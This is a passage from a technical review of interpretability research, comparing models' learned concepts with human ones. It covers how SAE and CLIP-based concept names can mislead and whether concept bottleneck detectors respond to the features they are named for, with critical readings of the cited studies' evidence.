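The second condition rules out scores that depend on one concept in a confusing way. A score that was high at 10 degrees, low at 11 and high again at 12 would depend only on temperature, but nobody could read the temperature from it. The definition allows several scores to follow the same concept, since a user can give them all the same name. Duplicates are therefore less of a problem than a concept split into pieces that each cover only some of its cases.

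Concept labels from an existing dataset may not match what a model's users mean by the same words. The large experiments don't test this, because they compare models with the pooled judgements of many people.

### Which image is the odd one out?

Most of these experiments use similarity judgements, because researchers cannot observe a person's concepts directly. A participant sees three images and picks the odd one out, which implies that the other two are more alike. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses 4.7 million such judgements of 1,854 objects, along with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier, from photographs of the same objects. For each simulated choice, the researchers treated the two images whose activations had the largest dot product as the similar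 pair.

A small number of sparse, non-negative dimensions could predict each set of choices. People's choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70, and both sets explained more than 80% of the variance in similarity. The dimensions were quite different, though. Two experts rated most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning that they concerned what an object is or what it is used for. The network had far more visual dimensions, such as "round", and mixed ones, such as "green and organic", which covers two human concepts. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

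When Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones, they found that the network only approximated the human dimensions and applied them less consistently. Many of the network's dimensions had looked interpretable before this comparison, because the image regions that drove them and the artificial images generated to maximise them both fitted the names people had given them.

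*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) examines at what level of detail people and models disagree. In the study, 473 people picked the odd one out from sets of three images. Some sets had images from three very different categories, some had three images from one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often several vision models agreed with the majority of participants, before and after training on human-like judgements. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time.

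| Triplets | Original models | After alignment | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at recognising category boundaries, which is close to what many of them were trained to do. They were worst at capturing relations between distant categories. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

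To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues first learned a linear transformation of a large vision model's activations that reproduced human choices, including how divided people were. They then used this "teacher" to label a large number of triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained the other models to match the labels. Afterwards, the models placed lizards closer to other animals. They also tended to be less certain about triplets that people took longer to answer. Some scores exceeded the human figure because individuals have quirks that a majority vote averages out, so this doesn't mean the models understood the images better than people do.

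Alignment also made the models more useful. Accuracy with only one labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the original models lacked some useful structure that human judgements can supply.

However, similarity judgements cannot show whether individual concepts match. Rotating the axes of a concept space, as in the example of the discs, changes neither distances nor dot products, so a model could agree perfectly with people on similarity even if none of its concepts matched a human one. The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues compared are more informative because sparsity and non-negativity favour particular axes, but this relies on the assumption that concepts are parts that add up.

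### Words, categories and typical examples

Results for language models are mixed. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, searched three Pythia models for "expert neurons", single units whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. They measured the similarity of two concepts by how many expert neurons they shared, and compared this measure with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84.

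The models' word embeddings, which are more commonly used for comparison, reached a correlation of at most 0.25. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the search for expert neurons used 400 sentences per concept, while each embedding came from a single word. Sentences about cats and dogs also share other words, such as "pet", so some of the shared neurons may respond to those words.

The study also shows two of the relations in the table together. A concept such as "dog" has many expert neurons, and many of these are also experts for other concepts. The overlap follows a human hierarchy. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts for "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with 8% or less in two control comparisons. So groups of neurons can reflect human relationships between concepts even if no single neuron matches a human concept.

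*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares language models' concepts with human categories, using psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. An orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash. The researchers clustered the items by their embeddings in more than 40 models and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. But the models captured little of what makes an item typical, and for most of them the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

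These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Shani and colleagues and Muttenthaler and colleagues both found that models group things much as people do but are less human-like about differences within a category. The typicality figures also come from input embeddings, and word embeddings did badly in the study of expert neurons too. It is probably also easier to rate pairs that range from unrelated words to near-synonyms than to rank the members of one category. Whether expert neurons would capture typicality is unknown but seems easy to test.

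Shani and colleagues go further and argue that people and language models organise concepts for different purposes. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is an item's embedding, $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding in its category and lower scores are better. The first term measures how much information about an item its category provides. Identifying one of eight animals takes three bits, for example, and dividing them into two groups of four supplies one of these. The second term measures how spread out the categories are, so finer categories raise the first term and lower the second.

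The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and are more useful for flexible reasoning. This conclusion seems too strong. The formula measures spread in a model's embedding space, and the models' clusters were produced by k-means, which tries to minimize that spread. The human categories would therefore look inefficient in almost any embedding space that wasn't built around them. A fairer test would also measure spread in a space derived from people's judgements, such as the 68 human dimensions.

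### When a missing concept distorts the others

A vocabulary that lacks a concept can also give a misleading picture of the concepts it does contain. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. The researchers call such a missing concept "frustrating".

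Their method looks for frustrating concepts in a network's activations:

1. They train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts, which gives a direction $q_r$ for each one. They also train an SAE on the same activations, which gives unlabelled directions $d_j$.
2. They train an ordinary classifier on the task and use it to find out which directions matter. If $p(a)$ is the classifier's probability for activation $a$ and $g(a)$ is the gradient of its logit, they average $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$ over activations with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. The result is a matrix $\bar F$.
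3. They calculate a similarity between directions that counts only differences relevant to the task:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \bar F v}{\sqrt{u^\top \bar F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \bar F v}}.$$

4. Two known concepts and an unlabelled direction form a frustrated triplet if

$$\mathrm{sign}\; s(q_r,q_l) \neq \mathrm{sign}\big[s(q_r,d_j)\,s(q_l,d_j)\big].$$

5. The frustration score of a pair is the largest value of $|s(q_r,d_j)\,s(q_l,d_j)|$ among its frustrated triplets, or zero if it has none.

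If two known concepts have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 with an SAE direction, one would expect them to be positively related to each other. If their similarity is −0.3 instead, the triplet is frustrated and contributes a score of 0.2. This is better described as a surprise than as a contradiction, the term Parisini and colleagues use, because three directions can have these similarities without any inconsistency. The score can never exceed 0.5, because two concepts that both align strongly with a third direction must also align with each other.

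In simulations of the traveller's problem, the average score was 0.20 for a round Earth and 0.13 for a flat one, a significant difference. Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two worlds. However, the example is flawed. On a round Earth of radius 1, the two distances at depth $d$ add up to $\pi(1-d)$, so together they determine the depth. The simulation also makes locations equally likely in every direction and at every depth, which gives the two distances a slightly positive correlation overall (about 0.14). The simulated data as a whole therefore lack the pattern of signs the example is meant to illustrate, which makes the higher score hard to interpret.

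A second experiment used 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each. The bottleneck model learned between 10 and 40 of these concepts. The rest were independent of the known concepts, reinforced the correlations between them, or opposed those correlations.

| Hidden concepts | Black-box accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Squared error on known concepts | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
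| Independent | 93.5% | 78.3% | 2.1 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcing | 93.6% | 71.8% | 40.9 | 0.028 |
| Opposing | 93.6% | 69.9% | 63.7 | 0.037 |

Opposing concepts gave the highest frustration scores and the lowest bottleneck accuracy, as predicted. But reinforcing concepts, which should not be frustrating, produced most of the same increase in frustration scores and drop in accuracy. The score therefore seems to partly reflect any correlation between known and hidden concepts.

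The researchers also derived the best accuracy that a classifier could reach from the true values of the known concepts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $T_1$ is the useful signal in the known concepts, and $T_3$ is the signal they carry about the hidden concepts through correlation. $T_2$ is positive if the two signals reinforce each other and negative if they conflict. $T_4$ is the signal in the hidden concepts that can't be recovered from the known ones, and $\sigma_y^2$ is label noise. In the experiment, $T_2$ averaged close to zero and $T_3$ was large, so correlated hidden concepts should have raised the best possible accuracy. Instead, the trained models did worse, and their errors on the known concepts rose sharply. This suggests that the known concepts had become harder for the models to predict from the activations,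 rather than less informative.

The tests on real data involved detecting sarcasm in news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. In the bird test, one model had the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another also had "solid wing pattern". Adding the third concept reduced the average frustration between the first two from 0.068 to 0.006, and the result for sarcasm was similar. Both differences were barely significant ($p = 0.049$, from ten overlapping splits of the data). Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, but neither gain was significant.

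In both tasks, the researchers chose a third concept they already knew had the frustrating pattern of correlations. They did not check whether adding an ordinary third concept would also have reduced the score. For sarcasm, the "concepts" were the outputs of another language model, not human judgements. The idea that a missing concept can distort the known ones is plausible and useful, but there is little evidence so far that this score can find a concept nobody has thought of.

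### Concepts people lack

A concept without a human counterpart is valuable if people can learn it. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge. They gave four top grandmasters positions that exemplified these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions.

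The grandmasters' improvement is stronger evidence that a concept is meaningful than its lack of a name would be, because noise from the extraction method would be unlikely to help them find better moves. But four players are too few to show how large the benefit is or whether weaker players would share it, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The grandmasters might also have learned what to play in certain positions without acquiring the same concept as AlphaZero. Testing the players on positions that look similar but don't involve the concept would help to distinguish these explanations.

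This kind of test is also unusually easy in chess, because a strong program can check whether a move is good. An immunologist who learned one of the unnamed concepts from the single-cell networks might need months of laboratory work to find out whether it was worth knowing.

### Change the model or the vocabulary?

If a model's concepts differ from people's, researchers can train the model to be more human-like, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, or people can learn new concepts from the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words to understand AI.

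With alignment, users don't have to learn anything, and the vision experiments suggest that it can also improve performance. Its main risk is that it could remove knowledge that people don't yet have. A chess program trained to think like a grandmaster would have had less to teach the four grandmasters who took part in the study. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgements contain errors and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with them is not always desirable.

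New words avoid this problem, but each one takes effort to learn. Nobody could memorise names for the tens of thousands of directions in an SAE, and many of those directions would not reappear in a second training run. A new word therefore seems worth introducing only for a concept that is stable, affects what the model does and helps people who learn it. Few extracted concepts have been shown to meet all three conditions.

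For a concept that does pass, a new word may be safer than the nearest familiar one. Someone who reads that a score stands for "truck" will assume that turtles don't affect it. An unfamiliar word gives them a reason to check what the concept covers.

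## How is an extracted concept named, and how can the name be wrong?

Few researchers coin new words for the concepts they extract. Most use existing words, which they choose in one of three ways.

The oldest way to name a concept is to show people the inputs that score highest on it and ask what those inputs have in common. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, paid crowd workers 10 cents per question for this kind of task. At that rate, five opinions on each of the 8,192 directions in their SAE would cost about $4,100. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection has SAEs with 16,384 directions for each of the 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and five opinions on each of those directions would cost over $200,000.

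The second way to name a concept is to find the word whose vector is closest to the concept's direction. This uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so any direction in CLIP's image space can be compared with the vector for any word. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used this method to name the directions of an SAE they had trained on CLIP's activations.

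The third way to name a direction is to have a language model read the passages that activate it most and write a description. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching SAEs that uses GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of Gemma Scope's directions. Such descriptions can be whole phrases. The explain-and-simulate score measures how well they predict activations.

### The nearest word always exists

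Let $p_c$ be the dictionary direction of concept $c$, $\mathcal{V}$ a list of words and $T(v)$ the vector that CLIP gives to word $v$. The concept's name is

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(p_c,\, T(v)\big).$$

Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as their list. The formula works only for directions in CLIP's own space. For other vision networks, Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) records how strongly a unit responds to each of many images, then picks the word whose CLIP scores on those images follow the most similar pattern.

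The formula returns the word with the highest similarity, even when no word in the list fits. Suppose one concept has similarities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 to "bridge", "river" and "tower", and another has similarities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Both get the name "bridge". A word can also seem to match by chance. If 20,000 words pointed in random directions in the 1,024-dimensional space that Rao and colleagues used, a meaningless direction would have a similarity of about 0.13 to its nearest word. The figure for CLIP won't be zero either, but it will differ because real word vectors aren't random.

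Low similarity between a concept and its name can suggest that the name is wrong. Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 SAE concepts, five each with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names. Concepts with higher similarity were more coherent, and their names tended to be more accurate. Some in the lowest group had no recognisable meaning. An analyst could therefore leave a concept unnamed if its best match is weak, although 15 concepts are too few to set a threshold.

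### When the right word is missing

Two of the concepts Rao and colleagues extracted were both named "bridge", but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added the more specific phrases to the vocabulary, those replaced "bridge" as the names. When they instead removed "bridge", the arch bridge concept was named "prague" and the suspension bridge concept "lisbon", and each city has a well-known bridge of that type. These names make some sense to a person who knows how they came about, but anyone else would assume that the network had recognised a city.

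La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found a similar gap with a different method. They name a unit with a logical formula such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". A segmentation model first marks where each concept on a list appears in each image. The algorithm then looks for the formula of up to three concepts whose regions best overlap the regions where the unit is active. The overlap score is the area that both sets of regions cover divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

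In a network trained to recognise scenes, one unit appeared to respond to shops or shop windows. The list of concepts came from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated indoor and outdoor scenes, and had no entry for either. The algorithm named the unit "trade name", with an overlap of only 0.093. After the researchers added the missing words, the algorithm used them in a new formula with a higher overlap.

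This is a good way to repair a name because users change the vocabulary and not the name itself. If someone adds a favourite word that fits the unit badly, the algorithm doesn't use it. But a person still has to notice that a word is missing, which is hard when the name is plausible. The name also depends on the choice of annotations. For the strongest activations, names from human annotations and names from the segmentation model shared only 56% of their concepts. One unit was named "CD player" using the human annotations and "video player" using the segmentation model.

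Wittenmayer and colleagues built a much larger vocabulary from common words, multi-word expressions and terms that often appear in image captions. They also placed each word in several kinds of sentence, since the usual template, "a photo of a …", favours nouns over verbs and adjectives. They still found bad names, because some textures and shapes have no everyday word and got the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles", which no vocabulary can fix if the language lacks the word.

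### Names that fit only the examples

A name can also be wrong because it describes the examples a researcher looked at better than it describes the concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined units in BERT, a language model, by reading the sentences that activated each one most. A unit's top sentences in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could have a different and equally obvious theme. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have been confident in a name that the other contradicted.

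In a more extreme case, La Rosa and Gilpin used images and annotations from ADE20K to name the units of a network trained to identify bird species. Among the best-matching names for the strongest activations were "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, neither of which has anything to do with telling birds apart. Both scored far higher than the average overlap of 0.077 obtained with bird photographs and a suitable vocabulary. Part of the difference may be that a pool table fills more of a picture than the markings on a wing.

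Top examples can be misleading within a single dataset too. Li and colleagues describe an expert who used their tool to examine a direction in Gemma 2 with the description "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool ranks passages by activation and by similarity in meaning to the description, then plots one ranking against the other. One passage that used "plant" to mean a factory ranked high on activation but low on similarity. The expert concluded that the direction responds mainly to the word, though it is also associated with vegetation.

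### Too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall measure errors in a concept's name. For a concept named "plants", precision is the share of activating inputs that are about plants, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of inputs about plants that activate the concept, so misses lower it.

As an invented example, suppose a direction is active on 40 of 1,000 sentences, 30 about vegetation and 10 about factories. The table compares four possible names for this direction.

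| Name | Sentences the name fits | Active sentences among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Living things" | 200 | 30 | 75% | 15% |
| "Plants" | 50 | 30 | 75% | 60% |
| "Garden plants" | 15 | 12 | 30% | 80% |
| "The word *plant*" | 42 | 38 | 95% | 90% |

"Living things" is too broad, because it leads people to expect the concept to be active on 170 sentences where it is inactive. "Garden plants" is too narrow and leaves 28 of the 40 activations unexplained. The best name mostly describes how a word is spelled, rather than a type of living thing. But if the ten highest-scoring sentences all used the word "plant" in the gardening sense, every name in the table would fit all ten.

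La Rosa and Gilpin measured area-based equivalents of precision and recall. For the strongest activations in the bird network, a fixed vocabulary of everyday objects produced names such as "bird" and "animal". On average, 67% of the active area lay inside the regions these names covered (precision), but the activations covered only 3% of those regions (recall). Names from a vocabulary with species, colours and body parts had more balanced but still poor scores, with a precision of 19% and a recall of 13%.

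People don't reliably object to names that are too broad. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate concept names on scales from 1 to 5. For the bird network, every picture contained a bird, so participants had little reason to reject a general name like "bird". General names scored higher than specific ones on whether they appeared in the active regions (3.83 against 3.32), although participants found the specific names far more relevant to the task (4.30 against 2.59).

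Testing a name on new cases reveals more. Another expert who used Li and colleagues' tool searched for superheroes and found a direction described as responding to superhero characters and their stories. A second direction nearby was also active on names such as Superman and Batman, and its top words suggested heroic films. It was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so "heroes", though a natural name, would not have fit. The expert decided that the direction responds to characters from entertainment franchises. That is a better guess, but it rests on a handful of examples, and Hercules has also appeared in many films.

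Huang, Geiger and colleagues made such checks systematic in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each description as a claim that a unit is active on every input that fits the description and on no others. They tested GPT-4's descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL this way and found high error rates even among the descriptions with the highest confidence scores.

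Automatic names for image concepts have the same weakness. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, used SAEs to divide broad labelled concepts into narrower ones, for example "contains onions" within "contains vegetables". They named the narrower concepts with CLIP and tested the names on ImageNet photographs with 20 participants. When a photograph had activated a concept, participants agreed that it showed the named thing 54.8% of the time and disagreed 38.7% of the time. For random photographs, they agreed 0.9% of the time. The study measured the names' precision but not their recall, because participants did not look for photographs that showed the named thing but had not activated the concept.

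### Absorption

Some misses follow from how SAEs work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this in *A Is for Absorption* (2024) when they studied SAE directions that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. One direction was active on words that start with S but not on "short", which activated a more specific direction instead. The researchers call this absorption, because the specific concept takes over cases that belong to the general one.

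This happens because giving a combination its own direction lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "short" as the sum of two directions, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. If training turns the second direction until it points along the sum, a single code rebuilds "short" perfectly, and "starts with S" is no longer active for that word. Other words that start with S are unaffected.

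The activation still contains the information about the first letter, but that information is now part of the direction for "short". Someone who checks the code for "starts with S" would conclude that the word starts with another letter. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, in which a broad concept breaks up into narrower ones that can each have a suitable name. After absorption, the broad concept still exists and its name still looks right. Checking its top examples doesn't help, because the missing words never appear among them.

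Matryoshka SAEs, the design that Wittenmayer and colleagues use, discourage absorption. Training requires a small first group of directions to rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. In *CFM*, the first group has about 65 of the 8,192 directions. A general concept in that group has to stay active on specific cases, because the group is tested without the directions that might replace it.

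This creates a new problem for naming, because a later direction only needs to add what the earlier ones leave out and so may not resemble the thing it helps represent. One direction in *CFM* responded to baked potatoes, but its nearest word was "Inspiron", a laptop brand. The direction for potatoes in general already supplied most of what makes a baked potato recognisable.

The researchers' solution is to add the directions of a concept's more general "parents" before looking for the nearest word:

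$$s_j = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\Big(p_j + \sum_{i \to j} p_i + b,\; T(v)\Big).$$

Here $i \to j$ means that concept $i$ is a parent of concept $j$. This holds if $i$ is active in at least 75% of the image patches where $j$ is active, with more weight on patches where $j$ is strongly active. The constant $b$ is what the SAE adds to every reconstruction. In practice, each direction is also weighted by how active it typically is. Adding the direction for potatoes produces a sensible name for the baked potato concept.

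However, the sum can also end up too close to the parent. In a group of concepts under "sun lounger", several of the more specific ones received overly general names. Wittenmayer and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack the right words or that CLIP may not link the images to them, but adding the parents could also contribute. Hill and colleagues found a related problem with the concept names in their own study. They asked participants whether the name of a narrower concept was an example of the broader one, and in 7.3% of the answers, participants said the two names meant the same thing.

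The method can also choose the wrong parents. To check its choices, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the top images for 1,000 pairs of parent and child concepts. GPT-5.5 rated both concepts as coherent in 727 pairs and picked one as more general in 376. Its pick matched the SAE's hierarchy in 300 of those 376 pairs, which is the reported accuracy of 80%. That figure doesn't cover the other pairs, and for many of them it is unclear whether the parent belongs in the name.

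### Named concepts against simple probes

Poor recall matters most when people rely on a concept to catch something dangerous. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this use by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a language model. For comparison, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations, using requests labelled as harmful or harmless.

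The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. The best single SAE direction did much worse and did not separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 directions worked on familiar kinds of requests but was clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Better names for the directions would not close this gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. The team lowered the priority of SAE research.

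Rao and colleagues had found a milder version of this result for images. They named SAE concepts after 102 labelled attributes of scenes and compared the concepts' activity with the labels. Their score is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false positives and misses. The SAE concepts scored 18.3%, while comparing each image directly with CLIP's vector for the attribute scored 22.0%. If a concept's name is known in advance, there seems to be little reason to search for the concept in an SAE.

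Peng, Movva and colleagues responded to such results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept that SAEs may be a poor choice for detecting a known concept, but argue that they are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody had thought of. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples. The distinction is reasonable, but unknown concepts are harder to name reliably. An analyst can use existing labels to test a detector for harmful intent, but a newly discovered concept has no labels, so the analyst has to name it first and then collect new examples that could prove the name wrong.

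### Evidence that names can be right

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared their automatic names with names from people. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a concept most, with the active regions highlighted, and described the concept in one or two words. The study covered 908 concepts, and 107 participants remained after the researchers removed unreliable ones. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the human and automatic names were in meaning. The automatic names were significantly closer to the human ones than names drawn at random from other concepts.

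This is an easy standard to beat, since "harbour" would be closer to "sailboat" than most random words are. A second test compared naming methods by asking GPT-5-mini whether the names of an image's ten strongest concepts matched something in the image. The names matched 42.8 percentage points more often than random names did, compared with 20.4 points for Rao and colleagues' earlier method. The improvement is substantial, but both tests start from images that activate a concept, so neither would detect the misses that absorption causes.

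Names can also be tested by using them in a task. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. The classifier used five SAE concepts for each type. The researchers relied only on the names to sort these into bird concepts, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". They then removed the others and tested the classifier on photographs with mixed backgrounds. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead reduced overall accuracy to 60.8%. Most of the names must have been roughly right for this to work, although one of the ten, "clic", was unhelpful.

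Wittenmayer and colleagues tried something similar with a model that writes captions. Another language model picked concepts whose names matched an object, and the researchers adjusted those concepts to remove the object from the caption. This worked for 77% of the captions that had mentioned a train, compared with 6% when they used CLIP's vector for the word instead. For forks, the named concepts worked 24% of the time and the word vector 62%. Across all the images, the named concepts worked only 5 percentage points more often than the word vectors.

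## Do detectors trained for a named concept respond to that concept?

In concept bottleneck models, people choose the concept names first and then train a detector for each one on labelled examples, so nobody has to name the concepts afterwards. But a label such as "red wing" only indicates which photographs should score highly, without marking where the wing is. The detector can therefore fit the labels equally well by using any other cue that sorts the training photographs in the same way.

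### When two concepts occur together

In this invented example, most birds with red wings in a training set also have hooked beaks. The table compares two detectors for "red wing", one that uses the wing and one that uses only the beak.

| Bird | Training birds | New birds | Detector using the wing | Detector using the beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, hooked beak | 48 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Red wing, straight beak | 2 | 25 | Yes | No |
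| Brown wing, hooked beak | 2 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Brown wing, straight beak | 48 | 25 | No | No |

The beak detector is right about 96 of the 100 training birds but only 50 of the new ones, which is no better than guessing. Without the four exceptions in the training set, both detectors would have the same training accuracy. If wings are often folded or blurred, and the wing detector misreads one in ten, it scores 90% in training, below the beak detector's 96%, so the beak looks like the better cue.

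In their study of coloured digits, Raman and colleagues raised the correlation between digit and colour from 0% to 100%, and concept accuracy rose with it. The detectors thus seemed to improve as it became harder to tell whether they were responding to digit or colour. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), all odd digits were green in training, and all even digits were green in the test. Every model failed, including the one the paper proposes. The second half of that model doesn't use colour to predict whether a digit is odd or even, so its accuracy rose to about 90% once it received the true digit, the largest improvement of any model. But its digit detector was still wrong, so somebody would have to notice the error and correct it.

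A simple remedy is to make errors on some examples count more in training. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) reports promising early results for this kind of loss weighting. In the bird example, counting each of the four exceptions 24 times would cut the beak detector's weighted training accuracy to 50%. But this gives a few photographs a lot of influence, so a single wrong label among them would do real harm. Weighting also can't help if there are no exceptions.

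Concept vectors found in a trained network have the same problem, since concepts that often occur together get similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the vectors to be closer to perpendicular while still pointing towards their concepts. The paper reports that this makes it easier to add or remove a single concept in an image. However, if the network recognises red wings by the beak, adjusting the vectors will not make it use the wing.

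Concepts offer some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then changed the pairings for the test. Their bottleneck models did better than ordinary networks, probably because an attribute such as "black wing" belongs to several species and so appears against several backgrounds. This sharing helps less when two attributes always occur together.

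### Saliency maps of concept detectors

A saliency map for each concept can show which parts of an image a detector uses. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made these maps for the bird model, using training photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. Training the two halves of the model separately didn't fix this. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often have similar maps. A user who sees only one map might therefore think the detector had used the right part of the bird, even though the same pixels also affected the predictions for unrelated concepts.

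These findings depend on the accuracy of the saliency maps. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird could mean that the detector uses the whole bird, or that the method also highlights areas the detector doesn't use.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, partly answered this objection with images of three playing cards, where the right evidence for each concept is obvious. In one dataset, they drew the cards at random from a full deck. In another, they used only six fixed hands, so that the two of hearts, for example, never appeared without the four of hearts.

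Concept accuracy was 99.93% with random cards and 99.99% with fixed hands. With random cards, the maps usually placed 70–80% of the positive relevance on the correct card, compared with 33% for an even spread. With fixed hands, that share was much lower for most detectors. Since the maps highlighted the correct card when cards were random, the lower share with fixed hands is unlikely to be just a fault of the maps. Even a concept accuracy of 99.99% can therefore be weak evidence that a detector responds to the card it is named for.

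Furby and colleagues therefore recommend varying the combinations of concepts and labelling each image separately, with a concept marked as present only if it is visible. Their results for chest X-rays support this less clearly. When they kept only X-rays with the most common set of findings, the maps for different findings looked alike. With varied findings the maps differed, but even for the best concepts, at most about 40% of the relevance fell in the regions radiologists had marked. The restricted data produced better maps for some findings, such as lung opacity.

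### Changing parts of the image

A more direct test is to change the image and measure how the concept score responds. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept's local region as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine the concept. If a detector respects locality, changes outside that region don't affect its score. The researchers measured this in three ways.

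| Measure | Change to the image | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Locality leakage | The worst possible change outside the local region | The score stays the same |
| Locality intervention | A different real image with the same value for the concept | The score stays the same |
| Locality masking | A patch hides either the concept's own region or another concept's region | Only hiding its own region changes the score |

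For an image $x$ and a concept $j$ with local region $L_j(x)$, locality leakage is

$$\max_{x'} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad x' = x \text{ inside } L_j(x),$$

averaged over concepts. An algorithm searches for the altered image $x'$ that moves the score most. Despite its name, this measure is not about extra information in a concept score.

The simplest test images contained up to eight objects, each independently a triangle or a square, so the detectors had no correlations to use. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4. With seven layers it was above 0.9, so changes elsewhere in the image could almost reverse a score. The altered images may be unrealistic, although the result also held for fairly small changes. It shows that detectors are vulnerable to changes in irrelevant pixels, but doesn't show that they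 normally depend on those pixels.

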